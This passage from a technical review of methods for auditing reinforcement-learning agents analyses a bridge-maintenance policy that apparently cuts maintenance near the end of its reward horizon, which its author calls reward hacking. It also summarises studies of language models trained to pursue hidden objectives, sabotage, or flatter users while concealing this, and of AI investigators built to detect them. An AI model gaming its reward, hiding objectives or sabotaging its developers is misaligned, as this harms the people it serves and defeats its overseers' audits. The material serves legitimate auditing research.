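| The budget reaches zero | 0.0001% | 0 |

Gross describes the policy's failure probability as slightly above the minimum. The first row shows that some policy never lets a bridge become poor, whereas this one fails in one run in 28. It would pass the 5% limit that Gross uses as an example but fail a limit of 1%.

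The rows also show that about a third of the runs in which a bridge becomes poor go on to a critical rating, and 30% of those end in failure. This is partly because bridges in bad condition deteriorate faster in this model, but a good policy would keep them from getting that far.

### Saliency and the alleged bias towards bridge 1

Gross then measured the gradient saliency of each input and averaged it over all reachable states. The last column below multiplies each gradient by the input's range to correct roughly for differences in units. This assumes that the network receives the raw numbers.

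| Input | Mean gradient | Range of the input | Gradient × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2.53 | 19 | 48 |
| Year within the budget cycle | 2.41 | 3 | 7 |
| Rating of bridge 1 | 2.09 | 9 | 19 |
| Remaining budget | 1.46 | 10 | 15 |
| Rating of bridge 2 | 1.28 | 9 | 12 |
| Rating of bridge 3 | 0.88 | 9 | 8 |
| Start flag | 0.64 | 1 | 0.6 |

The correction moves the year within the cycle from second to sixth, so its earlier high rank may only reflect its small range. But the three ratings share a scale, so units can't explain why bridge 1 ranks above the other two.

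The start flag is a useful control because it changes only once, after the first step, and so can't influence any later choice. Gross interprets its last-place ranking as confirmation that it plays no role. But its gradient is still 72% as large as that of bridge 3's rating, so a meaningless gradient can be large in this network. The no-fly zone's fixed coordinates had the same problem.

Gross also averaged the gradients over states in which one bridge was rated 3 or lower and the others 5 or higher. When bridge 1 was the worst, its rating ranked first among all inputs. When bridge 2 was the worst, bridge 1's rating still ranked first and bridge 2's came third. When bridge 3 was the worst, bridge 1's rating ranked third and bridge 3's sixth. Gross concludes that the policy has a structural bias towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3.

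### Why a coarser rating made no difference

Making bridge 1's rating less precise lowered the failure probability slightly, from 3.547% to 3.542%, although it should have done some harm if the rating matters so much. Gross replaced ratings of 0–3 with 2, 4–6 with 5 and 7–9 with 7 before passing them to the network. The bridge itself still deteriorated on the ten-point scale.

Both results can be true, because a steep gradient leads to more failures under coarsening only if three things happen:

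1. The coarser rating has to change the agent's choice. Suppose the network's score for major maintenance on bridge 1 exceeds its score for minor maintenance by 2 × (3.5 − rating). This difference has a steep gradient of −2 everywhere, and the agent chooses major maintenance at ratings up to 3 and minor maintenance from 4 upwards. Coarsening turns 3 into 2 and 4 into 5, and the choice stays the same at every rating. The agent relies completely on bridge 1's rating but needs only a coarse version of it.
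2. The changed choice has to affect the bridge's condition for long enough. If the agent skips a repair one year, it may order the repair the next year, before the bridge gets close to failing.
3. The effect on bridge 1 has to be visible in the total. The 3.55% is the probability that any of the three bridges fails. If bridge 1 accounted for only 0.02 percentage points of it, a 25% rise in bridge 1's failures would add just 0.005 points.

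The gradient therefore measures how steeply the network's output responds to small changes in the rating, and the coarsening test measures whether the lost detail affects failures. Neither measures whether the policy needs the rating at all. An auditor can test that by feeding the network the same rating for bridge 1 in every state. Gross ran a similar test in *COOL-MC*, the study of platelet stocks, by removing whole inputs. Removing the input for the freshest platelets raised the probability of running out more than elevenfold, while removing the input for pending orders had no effect.

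Gross concludes from the coarsening test that inspectors need only a rough category for bridge 1, but the test doesn't support this because it assigned every bridge to the correct category. A real inspector may record a 7 as a 6, which moves the bridge from the top category to the middle one, and Gross cites evidence that inspectors can differ by several points. The 2022 paper on the tool, *COOL-MC*, describes a stricter test. It allows every action that the policy would choose for any value in a category, rather than only the action for one stand-in value, and computes the best and worst results that these choices could produce. An auditor could use overlapping categories in the same way to represent inspectors' errors.

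### A direct test of the bias

A low gradient for bridge 3 doesn't necessarily mean that the policy neglects the bridge. A policy that gave bridge 3 major maintenance every year, whatever its rating, could have a gradient of zero for that rating and keep the bridge in excellent condition. The actual policy's most common choice offers some support for this reading. In 33.6% of states, it chooses minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3.

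The model checker could test the bias directly by computing the probability of failure for each bridge, but Gross reports only the probability that any of them fails. If bridge 3 caused most of the failures, the concern that the policy neglects it would be much more serious. Gross describes the bridges as heterogeneous, though, so bridge 3 might fail more often because it deteriorates faster. To account for this, an auditor could start the chain with bridge 3 rated 3 and the others rated 8, then compare the policy's failure probability with the lowest that any policy could achieve from the same state. Repeating this for bridges 1 and 2 would show whether the gap is largest when bridge 3 is the low-rated one.

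### False dates and the end of the run

Gross also gave the network false years, which, like coarsening, changes its inputs but not the environment. Years 0, 4, 8 and 12 became 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 became 17, and so on, so the network always received a year from the last budget cycle. This raised the failure probability from 3.55% to 7.54%. Substituting years from the other cycles left it at the baseline, so the increase is specific to the last cycle.

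Gross calls this a form of reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Gross's explanation is that the policy cuts maintenance towards the end because failures after year 20 don't count. The reward does encourage this. Major maintenance lowers the reward by 0.17 of a year's reward. With 16 rewarded years left, it makes up for that loss if it reduces that year's failure probability by about one percentage point, but with one rewarded year left, it has to reduce it by 17 points. These figures ignore discounting and the reward lost to later maintenance. In the final year the reward is zero whether or not the bridges survive, because the run ends either way.

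But the policy doesn't exploit this fully. Suppose all three bridges are rated 4 or better in year 16. They lose at most one point a year, so none can fail before the final year, and the agent would earn the most by doing nothing until the end. Yet the policy doesn't choose to do nothing on all three bridges in any of the 27,856 states of its chain.

Poor training could also explain the result. Early in training, runs that ended in failure may rarely have reached the last cycle, and actions in the final year never affect the reward. The network's choices in those years may therefore reflect poor training rather than a learned way to save money. Average spending in each year would help distinguish these explanations, since a policy that exploits the horizon should spend less from year 16 on, but Gross doesn't report it.

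The 7.54% is the risk of behaving for all 20 years as the policy normally behaves for only four, so it also isn't the risk in the last cycle. If the policy really does neglect the bridges near the end of a run, the more likely harm is that they are in bad condition when the run stops, so an auditor should compute their ratings in year 20. Whichever explanation is right, designers can use the same remedies: reward good final ratings, or leave the year out of the inputs and train on runs that end at random times.

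Gross used the same technique on the year within the budget cycle, fixing it at each of its four values in turn. The probability of an empty budget ranged from 0.14 to 4.9 in a million. The policy therefore responds to its position in the cycle, as the saliency ranking suggested. But all four probabilities are negligible, so this test doesn't show that the response matters for safety.

### Replacing one action with another

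Another test changes the output instead of the input. Gross replaced every choice of minor maintenance with major maintenance, which affected 37 of the 63 affordable combinations of actions, and rebuilt the chain. The probability of an empty budget rose from 1.2 to 22 in a million. Gross doesn't report what happened to the failure probability, which would have been more informative.

In a second test, Gross substituted major maintenance for every bridge replacement. The failure probability stayed at 3.55%, and Gross concludes that replacement is "entirely dispensable at no safety cost". That is true for this policy in this model, but perhaps only because the policy rarely replaces a bridge or can rarely afford to. A policy that never lets a bridge fail might still need replacements.

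The platelet study has a similar result that is easier to interpret. Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which changed the policy's choice in 11.8% of states. The probability of running out fell only from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross suggests that the policy places the larger order only when stocks are high enough to absorb a smaller one. But the policy can also respond to the lower stock by ordering more the next day. And 11.8% of states may be a much smaller share of days, because a state the system almost never reaches counts as much as one it reaches every week. To separate these explanations, an auditor could weight the states by how often they occur and replace the next day's order as well.

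### Who keeps to the budget

The agent can never overspend because the environment prevents it. If the network chooses a combination of actions that exceeds the budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable combination on its list. The first entry is to do nothing on all three bridges, which is always affordable, so exceeding the budget by one unit cancels all maintenance for the year.

This casts doubt on Gross's interpretation of the near-zero chance of an empty budget as a sign of conservative spending. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units. If the policy makes that choice every year from the start of a cycle, the budget falls from 10 units to 6, then to 2. In the third year, the choice costs more than the remaining budget, so the simulator blocks it and the budget never reaches zero.

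Another result suggests that such refusals occur. The budget runs out in about one run in a million, and doing nothing is then the only affordable action, yet no state is labeled as doing nothing. Unless the budget runs out only at the end of a run or just before a reload, the labels must record the action the network chose, not the one the simulator carried out. The claim that the policy always performs some maintenance would then be wrong wherever the simulator refused the chosen action. Gross doesn't report how many refusals there are.

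Blocking forbidden actions is often good design. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a grid with slippery floors and lava. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents rarely did. But an agent that trains behind a block may not learn the rule itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates this with a game in which two snakes try to cut each other off. Each agent played 1,000 games with a shield that blocked moves likely to cause a collision, and 1,000 without it:

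| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield | 906 | 698 |
| Shield and a penalty for each blocked move | 919 | 776 |

The three agents looked equally good with the shield on. When it was off, the agent that had never had a shield did best, probably because it had experienced collisions and learned to avoid them.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports a similar effect in a strategy game where most possible commands are invalid. Agents trained with a mask that hid many of the invalid commands scored 40 points on average on the largest map. When the researchers removed the mask, the agents averaged 17 points and tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Agents trained with a small penalty for invalid commands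 instead of a mask gave almost no invalid commands on that map, but they scored less than one point.

An auditor should therefore report both how often the whole system breaks the constraint and how often the policy would break it if nothing stopped it. The second figure can come from a count of interventions, which *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports for agents that received a shield only after training. This figure matters more if the block will be removed before the agent is in use. Designers who plan to remove it can do so gradually during training, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes, so that the agent starts to experience the consequences of forbidden actions. They can also penalise refused requests, which was an option in an older version of Gross's tool, according to its documentation, *MC PIA*.

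The simulator blocks overspending, which is realistic because a real authority would also refuse to overspend. But the action it substitutes is unrealistic, because an authority that couldn't afford three repairs would probably still pay for one or two. Some of the 3.55% failure probability may therefore come from the simulator's rule rather than the policy's choices. Recomputing the probability with a rule that drops one repair at a time until the rest are affordable would show how much.

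### What the exact number depends on

As with the sepsis benchmark, the accuracy of the result depends on the model, and small errors in the deterioration rates can produce larger relative errors in the failure probability. If a neglected bridge has a 30% chance of losing a point each year, it has a 2.7% chance of losing three points in three years. If the true yearly chance is 36%, that probability is 4.7%. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with a range of plausible rates and report the range of results.

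The model leaves out some dangers. Unmaintained bridges lose at most one rating point a year, so a bridge in good condition can't collapse suddenly. Yet Gross mentions the Carola Bridge in Dresden in the introduction as a reminder that bridges can fail without warning. The bridges in the model also deteriorate independently, which excludes a flood that damages all three, and the agent always knows their exact ratings.

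A more realistic model could quickly become too large. Three bridges with ten ratings each have 1,000 combinations of ratings, and ten bridges have 10 billion. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) notes that US inspection rules in force since 2022 require more detailed condition data, which enlarges the state space further. Building only the states that a policy can reach reduced Gross's model from 156,579 states to 27,856, but the chain still grows with every bridge. The tool also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. Remembering past inspections might help a policy recognise a bridge that is deteriorating unusually fast, but that memory would first have to be added to the state.

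## Agents with planted faults, used to test the audit itself

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an agent can't tell from that alone whether the agent is sound or the tools missed a fault. Researchers can find out how often the audit misses faults by running it on agents with planted faults, and how often it raises false alarms by running it on sound agents.

Suppose an audit method flags 12 of 20 hospital robots with a planted fault and 2 of 20 sound ones, and that one robot in five has such a fault in practice. Among 100 robots, the method would then flag 12 faulty and 8 sound ones, and pass 8 faulty and 72 sound ones. A flagged robot therefore has a 60% chance of being faulty, and a robot that passes has a 10% chance. The auditor needs the results from the planted cases to calculate these chances.

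A few of the studies above also had known answers. In the goal-identification study, for example, the researchers had set each Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal. But these studies tested whether people understood an agent, not whether they could find its faults.

### Game agents with built-in weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio came closer to this in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a road and then jump between logs across a river to reach lily pads. The table shows the results of 2,000 test games for each agent.

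| Agent | What the researchers did | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Tuned it to play well | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Let it see cars two to three times as far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Took away 10,000 points instead of 200 for a death in the river | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

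The fear-water agent would never have broken a constraint to stay out of the water. But it also never completed a level, because reaching a lily pad was worth only 5,000 points, too little to offset the risk of crossing on the logs.

After exclusions, 77 people watched clips of the three agents side by side and rated how far each could get and how much help it needed. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary. The researchers compared the ratings with the agents' results on a scale from 0 (the agents' relative standing matches exactly) to 1 (it is as wrong as possible):

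| Clips shown | Error in judging the level reached | Error in judging the need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Four of frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four of rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Six, one for each kind of situation | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long sequence from a bad situation to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Combining frequent and rare situations worked well on both questions, but adding four more kinds of clip made people's judgements worse. People were also least confident with this larger summary. The researchers suspect that the variety confused people and that too many clips showed the agents in rare or uncertain situations.

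People in the study also marked the regions where each agent needed practice, and the researchers scored these answers against the number of deaths in each region. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so people who correctly said that it needed practice there scored worse. The researchers knew the cause of the failure because they had planted it, but they wasted that knowledge by scoring people on deaths, which are only a symptom.

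### A player that couldn't see its own ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, asked people to find what was wrong with a flawed agent. They trained one normal agent to play Space Invaders and another with its own ship masked from its view. They chose this fault because it was hard to spot, whereas other faults showed in how the agent played. An agent that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers, and one that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half. The agent that couldn't see its own ship scored about as well as the normal one, and people couldn't pick it out by watching.

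The explanation was a counterfactual image, made by a generative network that changed the game screen as little as possible to get the agent to choose a different action. The display highlighted the changes. The flawed agent couldn't see its ship, so moving the ship couldn't change the agent's choice, and the ship never moved in that agent's images.

Sixty people, none of them machine learning experts, watched a video of each agent and answered the same two questions before and after studying ten explanations per agent. Half saw generated images, and the other half saw real screens, the closest matches among 25 million in which the agent had acted differently.

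| | Before | After generated images | Before | After real screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Named what it couldn't see | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The often-quoted rise from 57% to 90% measures how often people picked the flawed agent out of two. Naming the fault was harder, and 40% of people shown the generated images still failed, although they had only four objects to choose from. Guessing both the agent and the object would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the real screens barely helped. They may even have made people worse at picking the agent, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The real screens were perfectly realistic, but often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.

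Olson and colleagues adjusted a setting of the generative network specifically for the flawed agent, to make the changes in its images easier to see. In a real audit, nobody would know which agent needed the adjustment. Participants also knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, so the study couldn't measure how often people would wrongly flag a sound agent.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair it leads to

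Each of these studies tested one family of explanations. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to compare different families on the same faults. Its benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a broken agent and one explanation method to a language model that can write and run code. This model, called the coder, can use the method repeatedly, change the code, retrain the agent and submit a repair. A separate program that the coder can't alter then measures how well the repaired agent performs.

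The paper presents a design but no results. It describes a pilot run as the immediate next step, and no pilot results seem to be public as of early December 2026.

They list nine candidate faults in three environments:

| Environment | Planted fault |
|---|---|
| Treasure grid (6 by 6 squares) | Clipped rewards make large and small treasures look equally valuable |
| | A step penalty encourages the agent to hover near small treasures |
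| | The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| | The large treasure is worth 1.5 points instead of 10 |
| Data centre cooling | The agent trained on summer weather but runs in winter |
| | A temperature sensor reads 5°C too high |
| | The agent saves energy from moment to moment by switching settings back and forth, and breaks temperature limits over time |
| Traffic lights | The agent trained on quiet traffic but runs at rush hour |
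| | The agent switches lights back and forth, which raises the flow per second but lengthens the queues |

The discount fault, a discount factor of 0.3, makes the agent take a small treasure worth 1 point over a large one worth 10 that is two steps further away. When the agent could take the small treasure, the discounted value of the large one is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 points.

The reduced treasure is less certain to cause a failure. The longest trip on the grid is 10 steps, and a reward of 1.5 discounted by 0.99 per step is still worth 1.36 after that trip. If a run ended at the first treasure, a well-trained agent would therefore still go for the large one. The fault works only if the agent can keep collecting small treasures, so whoever plants it has to check that it changes the agent's behaviour.

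Two controls bracket the comparison. In one, the coder gets no explanation method and has to work from the code, the agent's parameters and the environment. In the other, called the cheat oracle, it gets a description of the fault in plain language. The repair score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the average performance of the repaired, broken or sound agent. The main version sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Suppose the sound agent earns 80 points and the broken one 20:

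| What the coder gets | Repaired agent's points | Score before clipping | Gain over no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 50 | 0.50 | |
| Reward bars | 65 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Saliency maps | 14 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Description of the fault | 77 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Rachum and colleagues also report the unclipped score, because clipping would raise the third score to 0 and hide that the "repair" made the agent worse.

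The score measures how much competence the repair restores, but an audit must also check compliance with constraints. A coder could restore the cooling agent's return and leave it overheating the servers. The same formula works for violations. If the broken agent overheats the servers in 12% of runs, the sound one in 2% and the repaired one in 10%, the repair has removed 2 of the 10 excess percentage points, for a score of 0.2.

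A good repair also doesn't prove that the coder understood the fault. It might spot a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the code. The score without any explanation method would then be close to 1, and explanations could barely improve it. The changes of season and traffic are better tests in this respect because there is no faulty line of code to find.

### Three predictions, one of them that explanations will do harm

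The researchers make three predictions:

- Different methods will help with different faults, so no single ranking of methods will be adequate.
- The cheat oracle will score highly but not always perfectly, because knowing what is wrong is not the same as being able to fix it.
- At least one method will make the coder do significantly worse on at least one fault than it does with no method.

They expect harm when a method's output points strongly to a symptom that is real but isn't the cause. With the bridge policy, for example, a coder who saw the steep gradient for bridge 1's rating might spend the whole session on a bias towards bridge 1, whether or not that bias causes any failures.

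The planned minimum of six runs for each pairing of a method with a fault may be too few to confirm the third prediction. The researchers mention the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which would give a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016, even if the method did worse in all six comparisons. Four methods and nine faults make 36 pairings, so under the planned correction for multiple tests, a single harmful pairing would need a p-value of at most 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, which requires at least ten runs. The researchers intend to set the final number of runs after the pilot.

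### Crediting each method in a combination

The basic design gives the coder one method at a time, but auditors normally use several. Rachum and colleagues therefore suggest giving the coder several methods at once and crediting each with its Shapley value, which is the method's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the methods could be added. SHAP uses the same average to credit input features.

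They give no example, but the driving study of alternative futures and reward bars has the numbers needed for one. The share of correct answers was 31% with clips only, 42% with alternative futures, 45% with reward bars and 64% with both.

| Order of arrival | Alternative futures add | Reward bars add |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative futures first | 42 − 31 = 11 | 64 − 42 = 22 |
| Reward bars first | 64 − 45 = 19 | 45 − 31 = 14 |
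| Average | 15 | 18 |

The two methods' credits, 15 and 18 percentage points, add up to the whole 33-point gain over clips alone. Each method added more when the other was present, so they complemented each other. With about 30 people per group, the 3-point difference between the credits means little.

A positive credit doesn't always mean a method is worth adding. Suppose a coder scores 0.30 with no method, 0.70 with reward bars, 0.50 with saliency maps and 0.60 with both. The maps add 0.20 if they come first and subtract 0.10 if they come second, so their average credit is 0.05. But an auditor who already has the bars would do better without the maps. The auditor should therefore look at the scores for the combinations as well as the credits.

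Each added method doubles the number of repair sessions needed. Four methods have 16 possible combinations, so testing each combination six times on each of nine faults would take 864 sessions. Doing the same for all seven methods on the researchers' list would take 6,912.

### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers have already run tests of this kind on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to identify it succeeded. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can repeat it. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Tools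 for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were both key to success. However, the researchers had also used this test to develop the investigator, so the results may be too favourable.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model with one additional tool at a time and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

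| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The same, with the investigator writing the openings | about 35% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Several tools produced useful evidence but didn't help the investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. In other runs it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One tool picked up features related to programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, but the investigator asked general questions about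 puzzles and coding. The prediction that some explanations will do harm is much more plausible for EvalXRL given these results, since its coder is also a language model.

The ten guesses make success easier, and false alarms carry no penalty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included sound models. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, because having no false alarms in two cases rules out only false-alarm rates above 78% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean test flights.

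### What carries over to control agents

The way researchers plant a fault affects which tools can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues found an average success rate of 51% on models trained with one combination of techniques and 22% on models trained to have the same behaviours with another. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that a tool for extracting words from a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. An auditor of control agents should therefore plant each fault in several ways, for instance by training one agent with the wrong reward from the start and switching another to the wrong reward halfway through training.

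Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen in ordinary language models. One model misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. An AI predictor then judged whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that had helped to find planted behaviours gave it no advantage over reading the conversation. The researchers' explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as something foreign in the model's internal activity, while a natural one depends on how the model responds to its input.

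This may be less of a problem for EvalXRL, where the faults affect how the agent learns its task or how well its training matches the conditions it meets. But nobody has tested that, and the researchers acknowledge that their list omits common real faults, such as errors in the data pipeline. Faults that arise naturally can fill part of the gap if the correct diagnosis is known. For example, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal in ordinary training, and moving the coin shows what an audit should find.

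The most successful tools in *AuditBench* work by getting a model to produce revealing text, so they have no direct counterpart for control agents. *Pando* (2026), a test on 720 language models with planted decision rules, found that questioning a model worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside it, provided the model's explanations were faithful. A robot's policy can't answer questions, so the comparable simple method is to run it from many different starting points and count what happens. An explanation tool for control agents should have to beat that method.

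With control agents, however, a simulator can measure how much harm a planted fault does. To test an audit of constraint adherence, a researcher could train one hospital robot without the penalty for slides, and another that recognises the forbidden strip only by its yellow tape. The second would comply until someone changed the tape. The researcher would measure both robots' violation rates with yellow and grey tape, mix them with sound robots, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which ones are faulty.

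## How conflicting findings become one assessment

An auditor who applies several methods to one agent may get findings that seem to contradict each other. For the bridge maintenance policy, bridge 1's rating appeared to matter most based on the gradients, yet making that rating coarser had almost no effect on failures. The auditor has to know what each method measures before combining such findings.

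### What each method can settle

| Method | Question | Access it needs | A claim it can refute | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting outcomes in runs | How often does the agent succeed or break a rule? | A way to run the agent, or reliable records | "Violations are rarer than 1 in 1,000" | What happens in untested conditions |
| Behaviour summary | What does the agent do in selected situations? | Recorded runs, often with Q-values | "It never does this" | How often it does it |
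| Reward decomposition | Which rewards does the agent expect? | An agent with a separate value for each reward | "It expects no penalty here" | Whether the expectation is correct |
| Saliency map | Which inputs affect an output in this state? | The network's weights, or many queries | "This output ignores that input" | Whether the input changes the action or the outcome |
| Changed inputs | Which changes alter the chosen action? | Queries to the policy | "The tape's colour never affects its choice" | Whether the agent ever meets such states |
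| Changed environment or action | What happens if something is different? | A simulator the auditor can reset and edit | "It has learned to fetch the coin" | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| Competence profile | Where do the agent's confidence and value estimates change? | Action probabilities and value estimates | "It is equally confident everywhere" | Whether its confidence is justified |
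| Extracted rules | Which short rules match the agent's choices? | Records of states and actions | "It always follows this rule" | What it does where no rule applies |
| Probabilistic model checking | How probable is an event? | A complete model of the environment | Any wrong probability for that model | Whether the model matches reality |
| Planted faults | How often does the audit find a fault? | The means to train altered agents | "A clean audit rules out this fault" | How well it finds other kinds of fault |

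Someone who buys an agent may be able to query it but not inspect its weights. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) shows what queries alone can reveal when the states are discrete. Its algorithm starts from one state, changes one variable at a time and continues for as long as the policy chooses the same action. It finds the connected set of states with the same action and the smallest changes to the state that would change the action. In a game where a taxi collects passengers, a trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger held in only 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Its decision to drive south from another position held in 125 states. Both results make sense. A pickup works in only one place, so a small set does not by itself show that a policy is fragile.

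### Why findings disagree

Two measurements can differ by chance, so the auditor should first compare their margins of error. If chance can't explain the difference, there are four other possible causes, which are easiest to check in the following order.

The findings may seem to conflict only because the methods measured different things. To check this, the auditor writes down exactly what each method measured and tries to construct an agent for which both findings would be true. This was possible for the bridge policy, because an agent that needs only a rough rating can still have a steep gradient with respect to that rating.

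The methods may disagree because they sampled different states. Suppose the colour of the yellow tape affects the hospital robot's choice in 40% of all possible states but in only 2% of the steps it takes during deliveries. Both figures can be right, because the robot spends most of its time far from the tape. Applying both methods to the same list of states, and counting each state equally often, tests whether sampling explains the disagreement. Many of the states that Elashkin and Grumberg's algorithm examines may never occur in a normal run, so it can find a weakness that ordinary test runs would never reveal. That weakness matters if something unusual could put the agent in one of those states.

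If the findings still disagree about the same question in the same states, one explanation may be unfaithful. The auditor then uses each explanation to predict what the policy will do after a specific change, and tests the prediction on the policy itself. For extracted rules, a simpler check is to count how often they match the agent's actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this match, the activation rate, and calculates it for each action. An average over all actions could hide that the rules fail for a rare but dangerous one.

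When both explanations pass these tests, the inconsistency is probably in the agent itself. The CoinRun agent's value estimates and actions, for example, reflected different goals. Auditors can check for this by creating a situation, like the permeable end wall, in which the two explanations predict different actions. Such an inconsistency belongs in the assessment as a separate finding, because explanations of one part of the agent don't apply to the other.

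### When a second finding adds little

Agreement between methods can be as misleading as disagreement. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a saliency method flags 60% of robots with a certain fault and 10% of sound ones, and that one robot in five has the fault. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag points to a fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{sound})} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6$$

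Before the test, the odds of a fault are 1 to 4. A flag multiplies them by 6, to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%, as before. How much a second flag adds depends on how often the second method flags robots that the first has already flagged:

| Second method that also flags the robot | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A saliency method with the same error rates, if its errors are independent | 6 | 90% |
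| A saliency method that always gives the same verdict as the first | 1 | 60% |
| A saliency method that repeats 90% of the first one's correct flags and 70% of its false ones | 1.3 | 66% |
| A test with grey tape that flags 90% of faulty robots and 5% of sound ones, whatever the map shows | 18 | 96% |

An auditor who wrongly assumes independence would report 90% when the true figure could be as low as 60%. Two saliency methods are rarely independent, because both use the same weights. If a hidden unit makes an irrelevant input look important in a plain gradient, it will probably do so in an average of gradients too. HIGHLIGHTS clips and reward bars both depend on Q-values, so both can miss a danger that the agent hasn't learned about. Test runs don't rely on the agent's estimates, but two sets of runs in the same simulator share any errors in its physics.

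An auditor can use planted faults to measure how much the two methods' errors depend on each other, but this takes many sound agents. If the first method flags only 10% of sound agents, the auditor needs about 300 of them to get 30 false flags and see how many the second method repeats.

### Six properties under one name

Calling an agent "auditable" can also hide disagreement between findings. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, splits auditability into six properties and tests each separately. Liu trained eight agents on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500 points, and eight on Acrobot, where it swings up a two-part arm and the worst score is −500. To describe the agents, Liu divided each input into four ranges, making 256 combinations in CartPole. Each extracted rule gives the action an agent usually took in one combination. Liu kept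 a rule only if the agent had taken that action at least 8 times and in at least 70% of cases.

| Property | What Liu tested | Result | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the record matches what ran | Passed | Why the agent acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Whether the compressed record can be restored exactly | Passed | What the agent learned |
| Rule coverage | How often some agent's rule applies in new runs | 98.3% of steps in CartPole, 95.7% in Acrobot | That the rule's action is right |
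| Behavioural agreement | How often two agents choose the same action in new states | 51.4% for one pair in CartPole | That the agents share a strategy |
| Composition quality | How well a policy made from all eight agents' rules performs | 206 points in CartPole, where the agents averaged 331 | That it settles conflicts between rules in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Whether action values estimated afterwards are accurate enough for combining agents | Failed in both tasks | That the combined policy will be an improvement |

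For trace integrity, each entry in the record includes a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so the codes no longer match if someone edits an entry later. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a record, and the check rejected the copy. Replaying the recorded actions also reproduced every step. As Liu points out, neither test can show that the program recorded events accurately in the first place.

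The composition result depended heavily on how Liu extracted the rules. In Acrobot, the combined policy scored −443 with rules taken from the agents' actions during training, which were partly random. It scored −142 with rules taken from each agent's most probable action. A set of rules may therefore score poorly because of how it was extracted rather than because of the agents.

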